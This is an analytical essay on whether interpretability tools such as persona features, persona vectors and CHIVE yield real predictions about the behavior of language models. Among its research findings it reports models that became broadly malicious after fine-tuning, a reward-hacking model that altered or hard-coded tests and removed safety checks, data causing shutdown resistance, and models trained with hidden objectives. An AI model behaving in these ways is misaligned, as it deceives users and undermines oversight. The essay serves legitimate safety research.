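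In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the misalignment does not require training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. For a user who gets nosebleeds in the sauna, the subtly wrong answer recommends a daily aspirin to thin the blood. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

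Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to simulate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, from its original training text. A malicious character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model picks up the character's other habits. They call a feature tied to such a character a persona feature. If they are right, developers might be able to use a persona feature to anticipate behavior that their usual tests have not revealed.

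### Narrowing 2.1 million latents to ten

To find these features, the team compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method known as model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version (the model before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant). They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and calculated for each latent

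rise = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before.

They averaged each latent's rise over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average rise. The latents are numbered by rank, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest rise.

Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and an automatic grader scored the answers to the 44 questions for malice. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misbehavior and tried each at 15 strengths. For each latent, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent. They then selected the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly. Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models also made those models behave better.

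The team interpreted the ten latents only after this step. Latent 10, the strongest, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules, and it distinguished these from other attempts to get around a model's restrictions with an AUROC of 0.93 (the ranking score that Huang and colleagues used, on which guessing gets 0.5). The team named it the "toxic persona" latent, and turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

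This search relied on the known misbehavior at almost every step. The team used questions known to elicit it, ranked the latents on models they knew to be misaligned, and picked the final ten by how much misbehavior each could produce. The label "toxic persona" is more independent of the misbehavior, since it is based largely on ordinary text and on chats unrelated to the fine-tuned models.

The team also checked how much the ranking depended on the 44 questions by repeating it with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, although two of the original ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know how a model would misbehave could therefore have found the most important latents on a list of 100, but not known which of the 100 mattered, because the steering step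 needs a known behavior to score.

### Separating misaligned models from aligned ones

The first predictive claim is that latent 10 shows whether a fine-tuned model is misaligned. Among the models the team examined, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the top latents, the average activation on a single question was enough to classify a model accurately.

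But the team had already scored these models and had selected latent 10 partly because it rose in nine of them, so for those nine the result reuses data that helped select the latent. By luck alone, any one latent would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of separating nine misaligned models from nine aligned ones, so about 43 of the 2.1 million might do so. Latent 10 is probably not one of these, because turning it up made GPT-4o malicious, which a latent that separated the models by luck would not be expected to do. Latent 10 was also active in the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which the team had not used in the ranking. Those models are new data points, but they came from the same procedure and misbehaved on the same questions.

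Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, including vulnerable code from public repositories and incorrect solutions to math problems. Several of the resulting models scored as misaligned even though latent 10 was not very active in them, so at face value the latent failed to detect these cases. The team concluded that this misalignment was probably a different effect, because the models had also become incoherent, good human data had produced nearly the same results as bad, and latent 10's activation had not risen.

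The first two reasons are good. When the team set aside the more incoherent models, misalignment fell below 1 percent. The third is circular if the question is how well latent 10 detects emergent misalignment, because latent 10 can never miss a case if a model counts as emergently misaligned only when latent 10 is active.

### A rise at 5 percent bad data

For the second claim, the team varied the share of bad answers in a training set of 6,000. In health, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25 percent of the answers were subtly wrong. In programming, it became mildly misaligned only when 75 percent of the answers contained insecure code. In both subjects, the activation of latent 10 rose substantially when only 5 percent of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0 percent. The team says the latent can sometimes predict that a training procedure will cause misalignment before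 their test shows it.

"Before" here means at a lower percentage of bad data. The model trained on 5 percent bad data was finished, and the paper does not report that it later misbehaved. The models that did misbehave were different ones, trained on more bad data. The experiment therefore shows that latent 10 is more sensitive to bad data than the 44 questions are, but not that it predicts whether the same model will later misbehave.

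The rise could still be a prediction about the 5 percent model if that model misbehaves too rarely for the test to catch. Suppose the team had collected ten answers to each question, 440 in all, and the model gave a malicious answer once in 500. The probability of seeing none would be

(1 − 1/500)⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 0.41,

so a score of zero would be quite likely. Many more samples, or questions closer to the training data, could show whether the latent had detected something real.

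Another possibility is that latent 10 only registers bad advice in the training data. Adding the latent to the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting the text of every wrong-advice dataset, so training on such text should raise the latent's activation whether or not the model becomes broadly malicious. On a wider set of tests, the score for writing insecure code was the first to rise above its baseline as the share of insecure code in the training data increased. The latent may therefore have been responding to a narrow fault that the model had already learned. Telling these explanations apart would require a dataset that raises latent 10 but never makes a model misaligned, however much of it the model is trained on.

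### The model that cheated on coding tests

The third claim involves reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that changed the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. The resulting model scored 0 percent on the 44 questions. Latent 10 was still more active in it than in a model trained on honest answers, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

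This model misbehaved more than the comparison model on three other tests. It was more likely to give confident answers that required tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. This is the strongest of the three claims because the internal signal and the misbehavior occurred in the same model, and the main test had missed the misbehavior.

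It still isn't a prediction in the sense that the argument from novel prediction requires. The team does not say that latent 10 led them to expect deception. They chose the three tests because they suspected that reward hacking has subtler side effects. Earlier researchers had also seen the tool deception in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and proposed reward hacking as a partial cause. The label also suggests the wrong kind of behavior. One would expect a toxic character to be cruel or hungry for power, but the model scored zero on the 44 questions that test for those traits.

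The steering results are also mixed. Turning up latent 10 in the original GPT-4o made the model sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but did not increase tool deception. Turning up a different latent, which is active when one character lies to another, did increase tool deception. For that behavior, latent 10 seems to be a sign that training had changed the model in some undesirable way, rather than the cause of the deception.

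The team also tried to repair the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on good health advice. Within 35 training steps, its misalignment score fell to 0.5 percent. Latent 10's activity fell too, but stayed above its original level. This model was more likely to write insecure code than one the team had repaired with secure code, so the leftover activity may have reflected a fault that the health advice had not removed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of differences in answer length. When answers were equally long, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

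Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their introduction. They leave it to future research to determine whether the method can identify problems "before they manifest." They also point out that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehavior, could readily reproduce it, and had a set of questions that brought it out.

### Forecasting a trait from the training data

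Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025, come closer to a real forecast. The method starts from a named trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), instead of from a model that has already gone wrong. The researchers instruct a model to show the trait, then instruct it to avoid the trait, and record the activations in both cases. The persona vector is

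v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

The projection of an answer onto v measures how far its activations point in the direction of the trait. To screen a training set, the researchers compare its answers with those the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = average projection of the training answers − average projection of the model's own answers.

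A large positive value for sycophancy implies that a model trained on the data will become more sycophantic. According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality*, the measure strongly predicts how a model's behavior will change after training, and developers can use it to filter out problematic data before training.

This satisfies premise 1 of the argument much better than the claims about latent 10 do. The researchers fix the vector using an existing model and predict the behavior of a model that nobody has trained yet, so they cannot have looked at that behavior first. It is harder to tell whether the prediction needed the vector, because anyone who reads a dataset full of flattery will expect a model trained on it to flatter.

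Predictions from persona features can be compared with results from several later studies. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior. When frontier models were shown a sample of the data and asked for a probability, their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. In the best method, one AI model inspected the dataset and another rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how often that kind of misbehavior had emerged in earlier training runs and how the target model behaved before training. This method reached an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out datasets and models without using any model's activations. The benchmark measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions,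 and the answers may not match how models behave in open conversation.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicted the spread of a trait from behavior alone. They trained models on unsafe medical advice, for instance, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to medical questions and to questions on other subjects. Across five models and many training settings, the rates approximately followed

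Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the two subjects. When they fitted the line to four models and applied it to the fifth, it explained a median of 67 percent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 percent of the variation in sycophancy. This method can't screen data in advance, because someone must first train the model and test it on the training subject. But it does mean that much of the apparently surprising spread of bad behavior is predictable from a single behavioral measurement.

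Predicting a model's behavior by reading its training data is much harder when the data look innocent. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary training material but cause behavior such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A frontier language model was correct 86 percent of the time. If a persona vector did well on these datasets, it would give developers information that most people cannot get from reading the data, although the language model would also be a strong baseline to beat.

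*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which implies that some features overlap. Training that strengthens one feature should therefore also strengthen its neighbors. The study found that features associated with misalignment-inducing data lie closer to features for harmful behavior than features associated with harmless data do. If this overlap causes misalignment, removing the training examples nearest to the toxic features should make the trained model less misaligned. Removing them reduced misalignment by 34.5 percent, more than removing examples at random or removing those that a language model judged harmful.

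A persona vector may not measure the trait it is named after. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared two such directions with judgments of written advice. The "impolite" direction separated contemptuous answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. The "sycophantic" direction should be low when an answer pushes back against the user, but its AUROC for telling answers built around pushback from answers with none was only 0.57, barely better than guessing. A forecast based on the "sycophantic" direction could therefore predict its value correctly and still be wrong about sycophancy. Persona vectors do seem to be durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant, which fits the view of Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already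 knows.

### Persona features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four models with public weights. They trained pairs of models, one on good advice and one on bad advice about the same subject, so that features that merely respond to the subject, such as medicine or law, would cancel out. In each model, they listed the 200 features that had risen most. They then selected roughly 30 that seemed relevant to misbehavior, such as features for manipulation or for prompts that ask a model to be evil, judging mainly by the features' labels.

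The labels were informative. About 20 percent of the selected features made a well-behaved model misaligned when the team amplified them. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced malicious answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice. In each of three models, the team also tried 50 features chosen at random from the same lists. These had also risen during training, but they almost never caused coherent misbehavior. In Gemma 2, for example, the average was 0.06 percent for the random features and 4.63 percent for the selected ones. The team chose the features by label before steering with them, so this counts as a modest successful prediction, though it concerns altered models.

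By contrast, how much a feature rose during harmful training did not indicate how much misbehavior it could cause. This matters for the early-warning claims about latent 10, which rely on a rise, because a feature can rise a lot and have little to do with the harm.

Vetter and colleagues then used the features to make a riskier prediction. All the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning came from language models. But if persona features originate in pretraining text, fine-tuning on human-written text that strongly activates a persona feature might strengthen it further and cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing.

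The first half of the prediction came true. When the team fine-tuned models on the 1,000 documents that most activated each feature, 21 of the 23 features became more active, and eight of those increases ranked among the 200 largest. The second half failed. For three of the features, the team turned the human-written documents into answers to suitable questions and trained models on them. Misalignment never exceeded 4.6 percent, and in that case 32 percent of the answers were incoherent. Training on the unedited documents worked even less well, because the models began to write like web pages.

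The team next had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these made Gemma 3 misaligned in 10.4 percent of its answers, with less than 10 percent incoherent. The content of the documents contributed to the misalignment, since training on questions and answers inspired by random documents led to only 4.0 percent misaligned answers. Something about the format or style of model-written text was also necessary, but the experiment does not show which.

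These results make a rising persona feature weaker evidence that a model will misbehave. Training on the web documents raised the features without causing coherent misalignment, so a warning based on the features alone would have been a false alarm. The persona account could still hold, because models that write like web pages may no longer be acting as assistants, and so cannot show what a misaligned assistant would do. But the account would then need an extra condition, that training must tie the character to the assistant's role, and the researchers proposed that interpretation after seeing the results.

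OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives some independent reason to think that the assistant's role matters. It applies the original method to the latents whose activation fell most during training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins, and it seems to represent ChatGPT's ordinary, practical tone. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. Many of the latents that repaired models in this way did little to make a healthy model misaligned when suppressed. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve both a rise in malicious characters and the loss of a protective one, and a monitor that tracked only latent 10 would miss the loss. The researchers speculate that training a model to adopt any new character, even a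 harmless one, suppresses the default assistant. This would be a good prediction to test, because the original experiments involved only harmful characters.

### Distance from the training data

Some researchers doubt that characters are needed to explain the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a model misbehaves most on questions that resemble its training data, as one would expect from ordinary learning. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt:

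distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

They then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil each answer was. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, so nearer prompts tended to get more evil answers. For the models without fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward.

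This forecast is impressive because it uses the internals of one model to predict which questions will draw bad answers from another that does not exist yet. That is more specific than predicting that the second model will be misaligned. It has some weaknesses. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers gave similar results. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem, and distance still predicted bad answers there. Small changes in wording, such as adding a random token to the end of a question, could change the answers considerably, and distance did not predict in which direction.

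To test the persona explanation, the team instructed the original models to be evil and gave them the same kind of questions. They reasoned that if fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character, the fine-tuned and instructed models should behave alike. The fine-tuned models again answered worst on the nearby prompts, but the average correlation for the instructed models was close to zero. The team concluded that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

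The correlations behind this average varied widely across the four instructed models, from −0.66 to +0.69. The argument also assumes that a character acquired through training would appear equally often in every conversation. An instruction to be evil applies to every question in the same way, but training might attach a character to certain kinds of question, so that it appears most often on questions similar to the training data. The results are therefore evidence against a persona that is equally active in all contexts, but they are compatible with a persona feature that is easier to activate in some contexts than in others.

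Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a single shared cause. They extracted a misalignment direction from a copy of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another copy trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, when it should have lowered the rate if both kinds of misalignment relied on the same direction. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. In GPT-4o, the ten latents had worked across models trained on different subjects, so how far the features transfer may depend on the model or on how researchers find them.

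### The collapse of role-play

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, accept that bad training may strengthen malicious characters but think it also damages the model's general ability to keep characters apart. If so, the model should become cruder and less consistent even when asked to play harmless roles, such as a schoolteacher or a retired farmer. If training only makes the default assistant more malicious, the model should still play these roles convincingly.

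Models played 100 characters and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per item. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 19 percent of the time before training, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code also made answers less consistent when the same character faced the same question again, and the measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent across four models. A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because the models still did about as well on a general knowledge test and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a task that required only looking up a number and repeating it.

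Role-played questionnaires are a better test than another set of questions about ruling the world because they differ more from the malicious answers that first drew attention to emergent misalignment. But harmless training on secure code also reduced consistency, by 60 percent, so misalignment doesn't explain most of that decline. The shift toward extreme answers distinguishes insecure-code training from secure-code training more clearly. After training on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of insecure code, a related measure of how far the characters' answers differ rose by only 4 to 16 percent, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error.

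Costa and Vicente then looked for the damage inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions the characters effectively varied along, using the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the characters varied equally along ten directions, PR would be 10, and if they all lay along a single line, it would be 1. The ratio was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. The characters' representations had become less varied, as the hypothesis implies. However, the questionnaires came first in the study and the activations second, so the internal measurement explains behavior that the researchers had already observed. It would become a prediction if someone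 measured the ratio in newly trained models and used it to forecast which of them would give the most extreme answers.

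## Whether the prediction would have come true anyway

The team used its "beginner" feature to predict that the model would give simpler tax advice. That might have happened anyway, since a helpful model might simplify its advice for any confused user. Premise 2 of the argument from novel prediction therefore requires that the predicted behavior be unlikely if the finding is false.

### Severe tests

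The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she calls a test of a hypothesis severe to the extent that the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. A surprising prediction usually provides a severe test, which may be why prediction seems impressive. But Mayo argues that a hypothesis can also pass a severe test without predicting anything.

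In Mayo's example, someone adds up the SAT scores of the students in a class, divides by the number of students, and claims that the class average is 1,100. Giere, who held that evidence cannot support a theory built to fit it, would object that the fit was guaranteed because the claim came entirely from the data. Mayo replies that this confuses two guarantees. The calculation would have produced a claim that fit the scores whatever they were, but the claim that the average is 1,100 would not have fit these scores if it were false. It has therefore passed about as severe a test as possible.

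Researchers can check a few internal findings against every relevant case. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, they could label an addition feature from its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A label that fits all of that activity could hardly be wrong about those sums. Most labels are based on only some of the relevant cases. A "beginner" label might rest on a few dozen passages that "writes short messages" fits equally well. Researchers then need a further test that the wrong label would probably fail.

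### How much a success is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on premise 2. Suppose the team gives the beginner finding a probability of 0.3 before the test, and thinks the model has a 0.8 chance of simplifying its tax advice if the finding is true. Let *q* be the chance that the model does so if the finding is false. After a success, the probability of the finding is

P(finding | success) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *q*).

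If most models simplify tax advice for confused users, *q* might be 0.6:

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42) ≈ 0.36.

The success has barely changed anything. If the behavior is so odd that *q* is only 0.05, then

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035) ≈ 0.87.

Odd behavior is often less likely even if the finding is true, but the ratio of that chance to the chance if the finding is false matters more than either one. If the odd behavior had only a 0.4 chance when the finding was true, observing it would still raise the probability of the finding to 0.77.

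Now suppose the team tried ten of these risky predictions, each with a 0.8 chance of success if the finding is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. A reader learns only that at least one succeeded. If the finding is true, that was almost certain. If it is false, and the ten results are independent, the chance was

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The probability of the finding is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.40) ≈ 0.52,

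well below the 0.87 that a reader would calculate after hearing about the success and assuming it was the only attempt.

The full count is far more informative. If four of the ten predictions succeeded, the probability that the finding is true is about 0.71, and if three did, it is about 0.03. If only one did, the probability falls to about 1 in 180,000, because a true finding should rarely produce nine failures. A paper that describes one striking success could be consistent with any of these counts.

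These probabilities are invented. To judge a real prediction, readers need to know what a forecaster without access to the model's internals would have expected, what happened on control inputs that should have had no effect, and how many other predictions failed.

### Testing explanations with CHIVE

The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the overall probability of the behavior, which was 0.66 in the first calculation and 0.275 in the second. A forecaster who has seen only the model's behavior can estimate this probability. In *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic and its fellows program, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues compared such forecasters with others who could also read a model's activations.

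The method CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) evaluates an explanation of a model's behavior by whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. For example, a user asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The responses usually gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should prevent it. The mistake occurred in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 after the change.

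To collect many such cases, the team took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviors that occurred at least 30 percent of the time. It defined each behavior with a yes-or-no question, which did not change after that. An Opus agent proposed causes and tested them in roughly 10 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling new responses in each. Another model answered the yes-or-no question for every response. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the team kept only cases that scored at least 8 out of 10.

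Because many of these explanations probably leave out important causes, the team relied on the measured results instead. It turned the experiments into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points." It counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the edit had changed it by at most 15. The false claims came from causes that the agent had selected as plausible enough to test, so a forecaster could not do well by accepting every claim that sounded reasonable. The model that described each edit had no information about the edit's effect.

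Three filters removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose result the team could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, the filters reduced the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294. The team also ran the comparison without the filters and reached the same conclusion.

### Forecasts with and without the model's internals

The main forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of three tools up to five times. The SAE listed the most active features at chosen tokens and their labels. The activation oracle, a model trained to interpret activations, answered questions about them. The natural-language autoencoder described individual activations in ordinary sentences. The forecaster could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because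 that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

None of the tools helped. The table gives each forecaster's AUROC for the Gemma claims (0.5 is guessing).

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
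| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more queries or showing more tokens made no difference. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The forecasters did use the tools. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick for preventing compiler optimization. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma had memorized this association, and the forecaster correctly changed its prediction. In another, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, having copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the forecaster wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.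 Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true ones.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the forecaster could already see both in the conversation. It needed to know whether that part of the prompt caused the behavior. In a sample of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal connection for only three.

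These results show that the tools' readings did not improve predictions of this kind, but not that the readings were wrong. A researcher who makes a successful prediction of this kind with such a tool should therefore assume that a careful reader of the conversation might have made it too. The study did not test attribution graphs, and its ban on interventions excluded steering. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the missing causal information might require access to a model's weights or circuits.

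Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether people need tools like the natural-language autoencoder to come up with an explanation. The researchers who introduced that tool had described four odd behaviors and the causes they found with it. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviors to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behavior, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One of the four was that Claude plans its rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues had published that finding in March 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data, but this objection does not apply to the other three.

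If a forecaster guesses the right explanation from behavior alone, a successful prediction can still support that explanation, but it is no evidence that looking inside the model was necessary. A baseline forecast is therefore most useful when the forecaster also explains her reasoning, since she could give a high probability either because the behavior is common or because she has guessed the mechanism.

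In another experiment, the team tested whether a model has useful information about itself that outsiders lack. They trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behavior, and it became about as good as Opus at predicting the effects of edits. But a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen did just as well, so self-knowledge does not seem to explain the improvement.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues apply the result to Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Most interpretability case studies in those reports include no comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence." They add that system cards often deal with more sophisticated behavior, which the model may represent more clearly.

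In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post, someone who appears to be co-author Samuel Marks calls the test fair and the result discouraging, but expects interpretability to help most where behavioral experiments are impractical. For instance, it is very hard to build a realistic test of whether a model would kill a person, and a model might avoid harming someone only because it recognizes the test. This is a good reason to want internal evidence, but it also makes predictions hard to check in those cases, so the tools would have to be shown to be reliable on cases that people can check.

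### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games. In a typical game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and auditors try to discover what it is. Marks and others ran a prominent one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. These games can test an auditor's conclusion severely, because the organizers know the right answer and a wrong method would be unlikely to arrive at a specific hidden objective. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the tools gave auditors a clear advantage in the 2025 game and in later ones.

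Their explanation for the difference is that training a model on a narrow hidden behavior tends to leave a concept in its activations that has no obvious reason to be there. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active when the reply begins but appear nowhere in the conversation. Similar strategies work on the models with hidden objectives. When an ordinary model makes a mistake, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so no active concept looks out of place. Success in an auditing game is therefore good evidence that a tool can detect implanted behavior, but weaker evidence that it can explain behavior nobody implanted.

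Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of a model that Marks and Johannes Treutlein had built with a hidden goal. Its goal is to satisfy the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One such bias is a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. After listing some law schools, 42 percent of 50 sampled responses told the user to call 911 about any crime, and 56 percent encouraged voting. When the team suppressed features related to these biases, the rates fell to 6 and 0 percent.

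The team knew the goal when it labeled the features, so the test was not blind. However, the team was surprised to find the features active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant.

### Inputs that should make no difference

A control input can make a weak prediction more useful. Suppose the team also asks the tax question with every term used correctly. If the beginner finding is true, there might be a 0.9 chance that the model gives its normal, detailed answer. If the finding is false because the model simplifies tax advice for most people, the chance might be only 0.4. When both results come out as the finding implies, its probability rises from 0.36 to

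(0.36 × 0.9) / (0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.4) ≈ 0.56.

The 180 strings that researchers compared with "@@" in the line-break experiment had a similar purpose, as did the false claims in CHIVE.

Controls can also show that researchers have misunderstood a successful result. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied math solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything after it correctly. They found layers near the end of each model that push it toward the sign it writes, and subtracted a direction associated with minus signs at those layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out calculus problems.

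The direction evidently represents "minus" rather than the error. When the researchers applied the same procedure to determinant problems that Llama had solved correctly, it reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because random directions of the same size reversed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across the five models in the study.

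### Unreported failures

Mayo illustrates selective reporting with a study that Leslie Kish described in 1959. Researchers had compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. They found some high correlations, but with so many pairs, a few were likely to occur by chance. Mayo holds that a hypothesis picked from so many comparisons has not passed a severe test.

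Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo changes the meaning of severity between her two examples. In the SAT example, she asks whether the particular claim would have fit the data if it were false, but in Kish's example she asks whether the search would have produced some impressive claim even if no real connection existed. Mayo replies that both uses reflect a single idea. Readers of interpretability papers need answers to both questions, because a label may fit its examples closely and still have been chosen as the best fit among a thousand candidates.

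Few papers give enough information to judge whether a prediction would have come true anyway. Lindsey and colleagues, who are unusually open about this, estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. They believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but say they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison.

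For most of the prompts outside the successful quarter, the researchers presumably never had an explanation clear enough to test, so the success rate does not mean that three quarters of their predictions failed. It does limit how far readers can generalize from the successes. A mechanism that passed its tests on one prompt may be real for that prompt, but a graph of the next prompt will probably not reveal one.

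"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems examined. It also describes a test on a random sample of 25 poems, in which features for "rabbit" and "green" were activated before the second line. The model ended the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. This result comes from a model altered by steering, but the random sample and the reported failures let readers estimate how reliable the effect is.

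### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers preregister a prediction by recording it, along with the result that would count as a success, before they see the relevant data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that interpretability needs preregistration because a claim that misses a fixed threshold cannot be quietly weakened until it passes. Three of that project's most useful results came from clear failures.

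Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar preregistered their study of sign errors, fixing six predictions for each of five models, along with the layers and problems they would test. The threshold for one of the 30 predictions was removed before any measurements, so they scored 29. They confirmed 23 and reported all six that failed.

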